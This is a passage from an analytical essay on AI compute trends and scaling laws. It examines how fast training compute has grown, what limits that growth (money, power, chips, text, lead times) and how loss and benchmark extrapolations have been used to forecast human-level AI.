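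Training compute along the line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months, growing 11.5-fold a year. An earlier version of the post, which AI Impacts quotes, rounded the doubling time to 3.5 months, so both figures appear in later discussions. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase over the same period.

OpenAI thought the trend might last a few more years. Start-ups were designing chips for AI, and researchers kept finding ways to spread training over more chips. The hardware for the largest runs had cost less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so spending seemed far from any absolute limit. OpenAI concluded that it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities". Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence might be near.

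Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Observers already knew roughly how much AI had improved since 2012, so if compute had grown much faster than they thought, they would have overestimated how much a given increase in compute improved AI. They would also have overestimated how long the growth could last, because faster growth reaches physical and financial limits sooner. If compute was a main driver of progress, then progress should slow down fairly soon, and the systems that exist by then should be disappointing.

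An invented example shows how the two parts combine. Suppose a test score rose by 20 points while everyone believed compute had risen 100-fold. Each factor of ten would seem to have added 10 points. If compute had really risen 100,000-fold, each factor of ten added only 4. Developers who can afford another thousandfold increase should therefore expect 12 more points rather than 30. At 11.5-fold growth a year, they would also use up that increase in less than three years.

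Garfinkel thought this pessimistic reading should be the default, because people usually interpret fast-growing inputs that way in other sciences. For example, spending on drug development has grown exponentially while the rate of new drugs has stayed about the same, and the industry treats this as a problem.

Garfinkel allowed one exception, which has three conditions. The forecaster must estimate how much compute is enough from evidence unrelated to recent returns on compute, such as evidence about the brain. Compute must reach that threshold before its growth hits its limits. And having that much compute must be nearly sufficient for quickly training systems that can do much of what people do. If all three conditions held, faster growth would bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. He doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for all three. The exception is,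 in effect, the argument from exponential growth, and its conditions are that argument's premises 2, 3 and 4.

If people judged AI's progress correctly but underestimated how much compute had grown, the return on compute was lower than they thought. If they also underestimated the progress, the return may not have been lower. Scaling laws have since made this inference less important because they directly measure how much loss falls as compute increases.

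### How soon would the money run out?

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. Compute for the largest runs was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so most of the growth had to come from spending. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, Carey calculated that a single run would cost $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, after 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would cost $200 billion, or 1 per cent of American GDP, after five to six years. (Carey's formula confuses years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year. Correcting this shortens the second range to between 4.5 and 5.5 years.) A further thousandfold fall in the price of computation from specialised chips would add three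 or four years, so Carey's outer limit was about ten years.

Growth in training compute fell below the trend well before funding ran out. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train in 2020, less than twice Carey's figure of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero, and by early 2021 no larger run was publicly known. The record had therefore less than doubled in about three years, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time would have meant ten doublings.

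But Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), say the trend continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. The two accounts differ mainly in where they start. Lohn and Musser's trend line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out, about five times the compute actually used to train it. Extending the line back at the same rate gives about 35 petaflop/s-days when AlphaGo Zero appeared, and AlphaGo Zero used some fifty times that. Growth had therefore almost stopped if measured from AlphaGo Zero, even though GPT-3 was only moderately below the trend line.

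Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of the trend at cloud-computing rates of about $450 per petaflop/s-day. If the trend had continued, the largest training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the entire American GDP by June 2026. Even if computation per dollar had doubled every two years, its cost would have passed GDP only eleven months later, in May 2027.

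They correctly concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. Continuing it to June 2026 would have required a training run of about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 10,000 times the largest that Epoch AI has recorded. They also expected AI research to shift partly from adding compute to developing better algorithms and more specialised applications, but developers kept adding compute very quickly, though more slowly than before.

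### How the definition changes the trend

Later researchers collected many more models than OpenAI had and found slower growth. Their 2022 analysis of 118 systems, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, put the doubling time at 5.7 months, compared with OpenAI's 3.4. They treated the very large models that companies began training in about 2015 as a separate group, whose compute doubled only every ten months.

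In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many models. It recommended 4 to 5-fold a year as a summary of the growth in training compute, but its separate estimates range more widely.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012 to 2018 | × 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| Notable models of all sizes | 2010 to May 2024 | × 4.1 | 5.9 months |
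| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | × 5.3 | 5.0 months |
| The same, without two AlphaGo systems | since 2018 | × 4.2 | 5.8 months |
| The same, with the AlphaGo systems | since 2018 | × 3.3 | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | × 9.5 | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | × 5.0 | 5.2 months |

Including two AlphaGo systems lowers the growth rate since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3. Epoch AI excluded them because they used most of their compute to simulate games, which few other models did, and because including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. The figure for language models is high because they started small and caught up with the largest AI systems in about 2020. Similarly, the parameter counts of the GPT models grew quickly because GPT-1 was tiny.

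Epoch AI tentatively suggests a similar explanation for the slowdown in the largest models around 2018. Until then, experiments had been small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could scale up by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters of chips.

The rate of 4 to 5-fold a year has been a good guide since 2020. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, and Epoch AI estimates that the model used 5 × 10²⁵. This match is partly hindsight, because a forecaster with only the data available before GPT-3 could have chosen any rate from about 3.2 to 6.9-fold a year, which would have predicted between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range still contains Epoch AI's estimate and is far narrower than the interval for parameter counts over a similar period.

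Garfinkel was therefore right that the growth OpenAI had measured would soon slow. His expectation that the resulting systems would disappoint has proved much less accurate. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Where the growth came from

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips, or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how much each contributed to the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Together, these give 3.6-fold growth a year, a little below the direct estimate of 4.2-fold because some models lack some of the figures. In logarithmic terms, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth,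 longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Developers may also have kept their chips busier, but this added only about 10 per cent a year among the 22 models with data.

Some of the gain in chip speed comes from lower precision, which means using fewer binary digits (bits) for each number. Lohn and Musser found that at the traditional 32 bits, Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 performed only 5 per cent more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. New chips could still train networks two to three times faster, because training often works with 16 bits or fewer. Precision can be halved only five times between 32 bits and one bit. If each halving doubled the speed, the total gain would be a factor of 32, equal to 2.3 years of growth at 4.5-fold a year, and network performance degrades long before precision reaches one bit.

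Longer training runs also provide a one-time gain in compute. Training time has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, but runs much longer than a year are unlikely under present conditions.

The reason is that a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot change anything once training begins. If the resources available to start a run improve by a factor of g each year, a run of T years achieves an amount of training proportional to

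T × g^(−T)

which is greatest when T = 1/ln g. The computation a dollar buys has been rising by 49 per cent a year, and better methods have been halving the compute required every eight months. Together these make g about 4.2, and the best length is 8 months. If the budget also grows 2.4-fold a year, g is about 10 and the best length is only 5 months. Real developers can add chips or change methods partway through, which makes longer runs worthwhile, but the calculation shows why fast progress favours short runs.

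If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else compensated, training compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold, or less than 3-fold if longer runs account for a third of the growth. Epoch AI thinks this could happen after 2027. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by training one model across several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

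### Text and communication between chips

The model with 100 trillion parameters in the previous section needs 2,000 trillion tokens of training text. That much usable text probably doesn't exist. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for poor quality and for training on the same text several times.

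At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a dense model with 15 trillion parameters, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train. That is about 54 times the largest run on record, and developers would reach it in early 2028 if training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year. Models that train on more than 20 tokens per parameter would run out of text sooner. Compute could keep growing after the text ran out, because models can also train on images, on text that other models write, and on their own attempts at problems, but developers would no longer be scaling up in the way the Chinchilla law describes.

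Adding chips also becomes less useful as a cluster grows, because the chips have to exchange results. Training proceeds in steps, one for each batch of text, and each step has to finish before the next can begin. GPT-3 used batches of 3.2 million tokens, so training on 2,000 trillion tokens at that batch size would take 625 million steps. Finishing in a year would leave only a twentieth of a second for each step. In that time, the computation has to run forwards and backwards through every layer. With GPT-3's 96 layers, that leaves about a quarter of a millisecond per layer in each direction for both arithmetic and communication between chips.

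More chips can speed up the arithmetic, but they don't shorten the delay as data travel between chips. Developers can take fewer steps by using larger batches, until the batches are so large that adding more text to each one barely improves the update. OpenAI reported that diminishing returns of this kind limited most large training runs from 2014 to 2016 to between 10 and 100 graphics processors. Researchers then found ways to use much larger batches, so this limit has moved before.

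### Power, chips and money

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) examined 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, while cost and power use doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power.

At those rates, a system a thousand times as fast as Colossus would arrive after 7.5 years, in late 2032. It would cost about $1.2 trillion and need 53 gigawatts. All the AI computing in the world drew tens of gigawatts in 2026, comparable to the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Nothing in physics rules out such a machine, but it alone would need about as much power as all AI computing used in 2026.

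Chip production is also limited. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor closely together, as the bottlenecks in 2025, rather than the making of the processors themselves.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If GPT-4 cost $100 million in early 2023, then at this rate the largest run would cost $200 billion, Carey's limit for a government-funded run, by late 2031. That is about eight years later than on the faster trend Carey was examining.

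The industry's total spending is already close to what once seemed a distant limit. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital expenditure will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, the figure OpenAI gave in 2018 for the whole world's hardware budget and almost 1 per cent of world output. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow within months, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing their spending.

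### Longer lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in training compute would slow even if investors had enough money, because larger projects take longer to build and investors want to see the returns from one before they pay for another ten times as large.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
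| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When Epoch AI made its forecast, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030, but Epoch AI expected it in about 2035 after accounting for the delays.

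The size of the effect is uncertain. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years is normal, and developers can apply for permits before they have raised the money. Epoch AI acknowledged that the true delay might be only half as long. It also applied the argument mainly to a company's total compute, and a company can keep enlarging its biggest training run for another year or two by giving it a larger share of that total.

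The slowdown had not appeared in OpenAI's spending by the following spring. Brockman, now the company's president, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is faster growth than the 2.2-fold rate Epoch AI started from, so investors were evidently willing to fund the next increase before seeing returns on the last one. But many of the projects with the longest lead times are still under construction, and a delay in those would not show until later in the decade.

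### New capacity and the largest run in late 2026

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further within that period, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet entered Nvidia's sales figures.

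This is a growth rate for new capacity. The total stock of chips can grow at a different rate, and so can the part of it that a company devotes to one model.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold each quarter, since 2024 | × 2.5 | 7.5 years |
| World stock of AI computing power, in 2025 | × 3 | 6.3 years |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | × 3.3 | 5.8 years |
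| OpenAI's computing power, in 2024 and 2025 | × 4 | 5.0 years |
| Largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | × 5 | 4.3 years |

At the 4.5-fold rate used in the previous section, a thousandfold rise takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4.5 = 4.6 years.

The stock of AI chips grew faster than sales in 2025 because of the earlier surge, but it cannot keep doing so. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, three times as many as a year earlier, so about 13 million of them were new that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, 2026 adds 33 million and the stock grows 2.7-fold. In 2027 the stock grows less than 2.6-fold, and its annual growth keeps falling towards 2.5-fold.

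OpenAI's computing power grew faster than the world's because the company's share of the world total rose. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the operational total at the end of 2025. Starting from 20 per cent, if the two companies grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold, they will reach 80 per cent in just under five years, or in three years if the world grows only 2.5-fold. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, so $1 trillion in 2027 would become at least $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

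Training runs have grown faster still, by running for longer and by using a larger share of each company's chips. Companies also need those chips to serve users and do research. Developers use a great deal of compute on experiments before they commit to a large run, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes.

The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. This is 1,600 times the compute used for GPT-3, or 4.2-fold growth a year over five years. It also almost exactly matches Carey's estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, which used a median estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Carey thought OpenAI's trend would reach that amount by early 2022. Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, so reaching this threshold did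 not have the effect that Garfinkel's exception requires.

Several models released since then are probably larger, but their developers have not published the figures. The hardware to stay on trend exists. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026. Epoch AI projected that the Colossus 2 data centre would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 30 per cent utilisation, it could perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months.

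Construction plans suggest slower growth after that. The largest site due by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. That is 3.4 times as much as Colossus 2 a year and a half earlier, or 2.2-fold growth a year. Growth could still be faster, because someone may announce a larger site and developers can combine several.

Training the model with 100 trillion parameters takes 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,400 times as much compute as Grok 4. Training runs reach that size in late 2030 if they grow 4.5-fold a year, and in early 2034 if they grow 2.5-fold a year. If they grow at the faster rate until the start of 2028 and at the slower one afterwards, they reach it in mid-2032. The slowdown matters less for forecasts with a lower compute threshold. Growing to ten times the compute of Grok 4 takes 1.5 years at the faster rate and 2.5 years at the slower one.

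## What more scale buys, and where human level lies

If training compute does grow another thousandfold, the argument for human-level AI depends on premises 3 and 4, that some identifiable scale is enough and that capability follows scale without long delay. Scaling laws partly test both premises, because they predict how far the loss falls as compute grows. The harder part is inferring from the loss how much useful work a model can do.

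### How far tenfold compute lowers the loss

In the Chinchilla loss formula, the avoidable loss is everything above the floor, E. If a developer always splits compute in the best way between parameters and tokens, both avoidable terms shrink together, and

avoidable loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

where C is training compute. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the exponent is −0.155. Ten times the compute then cuts the avoidable loss by 30 per cent, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The corrected values are a little kinder. They give an exponent of −0.178, a cut of 34 per cent for each factor of ten, and a halving for every 49-fold increase. The figures below use the corrected values unless they say otherwise.

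Each tenfold increase in compute requires ten times as much added compute as the last and removes about a third less avoidable loss. A compute-optimal model trained with GPT-3's compute has an avoidable loss of 0.174. The first tenfold increase removes 0.059 of that, the second 0.039 and the third 0.026. If methods stay the same, the avoidable loss halves about every 2.6 years when compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and about every 4.2 years when it grows 2.5-fold.

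### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from these laws. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that when AI companies' charts show reassuringly straight lines, compute is usually on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI's chart for its o1 model shows accuracy on a mathematics competition rising steadily, but each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much computation as the one before. Computer scientists normally consider a method a failure if it needs exponentially more resources for each equal gain.

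Ord then uses the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a millionfold increase in compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Better methods reduce the compute needed for any given loss, but in Ord's account they do so by a constant factor and leave the curve just as steep.

The 20th power overstates the problem somewhat, because it describes the total loss, most of which is unavoidable at GPT-3's scale. The best total loss with GPT-3's compute is 1.991, and 1.817 of that is the fitted unpredictability of the text, so no amount of compute could halve the total. For the avoidable part alone, the compute needed grows as roughly the 5.6th power of accuracy, or the 6.5th with the published values, which is still very steep. Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, and a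 compute-optimal model trained with that much would have a total loss only 6 per cent lower.

So the returns in loss are poor, and the dispute is over how much that matters. Ord acknowledges that progress over time has been impressive and that each new GPT model was noticeably better than the last. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, enough to cut the avoidable loss by slightly more than half according to the formula. Another 70-fold increase would take 2.8 years if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and 4.6 years if it grows 2.5-fold.

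Ord also accepts that a model's value may rise much faster than its accuracy. A well-funded developer could then build a model worth the expense before running out of money. In February 2026, Ord restated the main point in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, which is that inputs cannot grow exponentially forever, so the steady gains from that growth are temporary. Ord expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards.

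### Small gains and long tasks

The best-developed reply to Ord concerns long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model of a task with many steps. A model completes each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ, so the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

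H = ln s ÷ ln p

A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a 50 per cent chance of getting 69 steps in a row right, since ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 69. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of getting 693 in a row right. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

The same formula shows how progress can appear to stall when it hasn't. As accuracy per step rises from 50 per cent to 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98, the task length doubles each time, from 1 step to 32. A chart of accuracy alone would show a curve flattening towards 100 per cent.

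This is a good reason not to judge returns by short tests, but the scaling law still implies slow gains. When p is near 1, the task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. If errors per step fell only in proportion to the avoidable loss, doubling the length would take 49 times the compute, or 2.6 years at recent growth rates. But Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length had been doubling every seven months. Either errors on the steps that matter fall much faster than the average error over all text, or something other than lower loss explains the faster doubling. The end of this section gives evidence for the second possibility.

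Longer tasks may not pay for themselves either. One participant in the discussion with Ord noted that if a person's time is worth a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, so its value would not keep up with compute costs that more than double. The participant thought the assumption of a constant wage implausible, and it probably is, since a model that can finish a whole project saves its user from dividing it up and checking the pieces.

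### When the steps are not independent

The assumption of a constant, independent error rate fails in Sinha and colleagues' own experiments. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had lost the correct total more than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

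The decline came partly from the growing length of the text the model had to read. To look for another cause, the researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers it contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text seems to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. The effect persisted in larger models.

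Models completed many more steps in a single turn when they could reason in writing before answering. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

Self-correction makes the simple model err in the opposite direction, by underestimating how long a task an AI can complete. If a programmer's tests catch nine mistakes in ten and the AI repairs them, an AI that gets 99 per cent of steps right performs like one that gets 99.9 per cent right. The task length at which it succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693, without any gain in its accuracy per step.

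Mistakes also cluster by task. Suppose a model is 99.9 per cent accurate on half of its tasks and 90 per cent accurate on the other half. Its average accuracy is just under 95 per cent, for which the formula gives a 50 per cent point of 13 steps. The true figure is about 33, because the model completes nearly all of the easier tasks at that length. Making it even better at the easier half barely raises the 50 per cent point, so progress depends on the harder half, and average accuracy is a poor guide to that progress.

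### Extending benchmark scores to the human level

None of this shows what scale is enough for human-level work. In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried to find that scale in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an essay based on OpenAI's published test results for GPT-3 and its smaller versions. Finnveden rescaled each test so that guessing scored zero and the best achievable performance scored one, plotted the scores against loss, and extended the trends. Finnveden then used a scaling law to convert loss into compute.

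The essay concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cost of about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute (3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP) would be enough. That would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, but Finnveden expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3's level, the 1,000-fold increase arrives at the end of 2024 and the larger increases between early 2028 and mid-2029.

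In 2023 Finnveden added PaLM 2 and GPT-4 to the graphs, although OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only a few of the tests. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, GPT-3 had scored 79.3 per cent, GPT-4 scored 95.3 and people score about 95.6. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, GPT-3 had scored 77.7, GPT-4 scored 87.5 and people score 94. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times GPT-3's compute. It therefore reached about human level on HellaSwag with less than a tenth of the compute that the essay had given as its lower limit, and closed most of the gap between GPT-3 and people on WinoGrande.

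If anything, the forecast was therefore too cautious about the tests. Some of the gap is due to better methods and data, which Finnveden had expected to help. GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag in March 2023 but could not do most of their work. The tests in the GPT-3 paper were the ones researchers had available, and a model can match people on all of them well before it reaches human-level capability. An extrapolation from these tests can therefore correctly predict when scores will reach 100 per cent without giving a date for premise 3.

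### The direct approach

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed working from the loss itself, which avoids having to choose tests. Besiroglu is also the lead author of the 2024 paper that corrected the Chinchilla values.

If the floor E is the true unpredictability of human text, the avoidable loss measures how far the model's predictions are from those of a perfect predictor of what people write. It is then also the average evidence each token gives about whether a person or the model wrote a passage.

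Consider an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities exactly and starts at even odds. The logarithm of the odds moves by an average of R per token, where R is the avoidable loss. To become 90 per cent sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and the number of tokens this takes is about

k = ln 9 ÷ R = 2.2 ÷ R

For GPT-3, R is 0.19 and k is about 12 tokens. For a compute-optimal model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, R is 0.047 and k is 47 tokens.

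People are much worse than the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu use a slowdown factor, the number of times as many tokens a person needs. With a factor of 100, a person would need 4,700 tokens to distinguish the text of the model with Grok 4's compute from human text.

If a model can write a scientific paper that no competent reader can distinguish from a scientist's, it can presumably do the work that writing the paper requires. The forecaster chooses a length of text that represents the task, works out how small R must be for the judge to fail over that length, and uses the scaling law to find the compute needed to reach that R. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the Chinchilla law gives these requirements.

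| Slowdown factor for human judges | Avoidable loss needed | Compute, corrected law | Compute, published law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.00022 | 6 × 10³⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10⁴³ FLOP |
| 10 | 0.0022 | 1 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10³⁶ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.022 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

A tenfold change in either the slowdown or the length of the task changes the compute required by a factor of about 400,000 under the corrected law, or nearly 3 million under the law that was current when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4, it would reach the amount required by the corrected law in spring 2028 with a slowdown of 100, and in late 2036 with a slowdown of 10. The loss formula removes the need to choose an anchor from biology, but the slowdown and the task length matter just as much as that choice, and nobody has measured the slowdown well.

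Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound on compute, because perfect imitation is a stricter requirement than doing the job. A model could write an excellent paper that an expert would immediately recognise as a machine's. Developers can also train a model directly on the job. Later results are consistent with an upper bound. By 2025, models could complete tasks thousands of steps long, as in the dictionary experiment, with at most a sixtieth of that compute, according to the table.

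The bound could fail because it assumes that the fitted floor, E, equals the true unpredictability of text, and the standard error in E is about 0.03. If text is really 0.03 more predictable than the fit implies, then however much compute goes into the model, an ideal judge will identify it after about 73 tokens, and a person who needs 100 times as many tokens will do so after about 7,300. Both would identify it before the end of the paper, so all the requirements in the table would become infinite. Published text also leaves out most of the work behind it. A scientist's paper is the product of months of experiments and discarded drafts, so learning to write what comes next in a finished paper may not teach a model how to produce the findings.

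### People are poor at predicting text

A simpler idea is to measure how well people predict the next token and look for the scale at which models match them. In early comparisons, models still seemed to be behind. A widely cited 2020 presentation put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, though on different texts. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the human figure to researchers who had asked people to rate how human some sentences seemed, fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak language models, and extrapolated it far beyond those models.

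Shlegeris and colleagues measured people directly with a game in which 60 participants read web text one token at a time and guessed each next token. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. A network with 125 million parameters, about the size of GPT-1, beat every participant. Practice barely helped, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, about five hours of play, stayed near the average.

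Some of the gap arises because people are unfamiliar with how models divide text into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. In a second game, 54 people judged which of two tokens actually came next and rated their confidence, and the researchers used these answers to estimate human perplexity. People again did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large, from 2019.

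A forecaster who set the threshold at people's own loss on next-word prediction would have announced human-level AI in about 2019, when models could not reliably answer questions or write working programs. People write, plan and argue without being able to predict each other's next word, so there was little reason to expect their skill at prediction to match their other skills. The direct approach sets the threshold at or near zero avoidable loss, which may be out of reach for any model. Human-level work lies somewhere between these two thresholds, but the loss curve doesn't show where.

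### From loss to test scores

Even without a threshold, loss would be useful if capability rose smoothly as loss fell, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) gathered existing data on how task scores change with loss. After allowing for a mathematical transformation of the scores, they found a close fit to a linear trend only 39 per cent of the time. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which reviews this research, lists some tasks on which scores rise suddenly, some on which larger models do worse, and some on which scores fall before they recover.

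Sudden rises can occur even when the underlying improvement is smooth. If a correct answer needs ten tokens in a row to be right, a model with 80 per cent accuracy per token succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and one with 95 per cent succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Giving partial credit removes some of these jumps, but not all.

Short extrapolations have been more accurate. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, and the average error across all tasks was 4 points. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examined thousands of public models and found that, for most tasks, the best score achievable with a given amount of compute follows an S-shaped curve that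 is stable over time. The main exception was mathematical reasoning. Two teams with equal compute could also end up with very different models.

These results are compatible. A forecaster can predict a score fairly well when small models do better than chance on the test and the forecast does not extend to much larger models. Premise 3 requires predictions about work that no existing model can do, at hundreds or thousands of times the compute, across most of the tasks people do. If four in ten trends are predictable, a forecast covering all ten will depend heavily on the six that are not.

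*Small-Scale Experiments* cites one finding that supports loss as a measure of capability. When researchers keep the training data fixed, models with equal loss have about equal capability, even if they differ in size, design or training settings. But developers change their data all the time, and they also do a great deal of training after the stage that loss measures.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

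In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models back to GPT-3.5. It measured them on its own code, so the figures are not comparable with those from the Chinchilla formula. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss (log-perplexity) of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Most of the fall is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has dropped about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

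Pachocki argues that intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that most of what developers do besides this first stage of training is "harnessing" it. On that view, the listed losses should correspond to abilities, but the list matches them only after the abilities have appeared. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A forecaster in 2023 could have extended the curve from 0.91 to 0.76 without knowing that a model with a loss of 0.76 could produce new mathematics.

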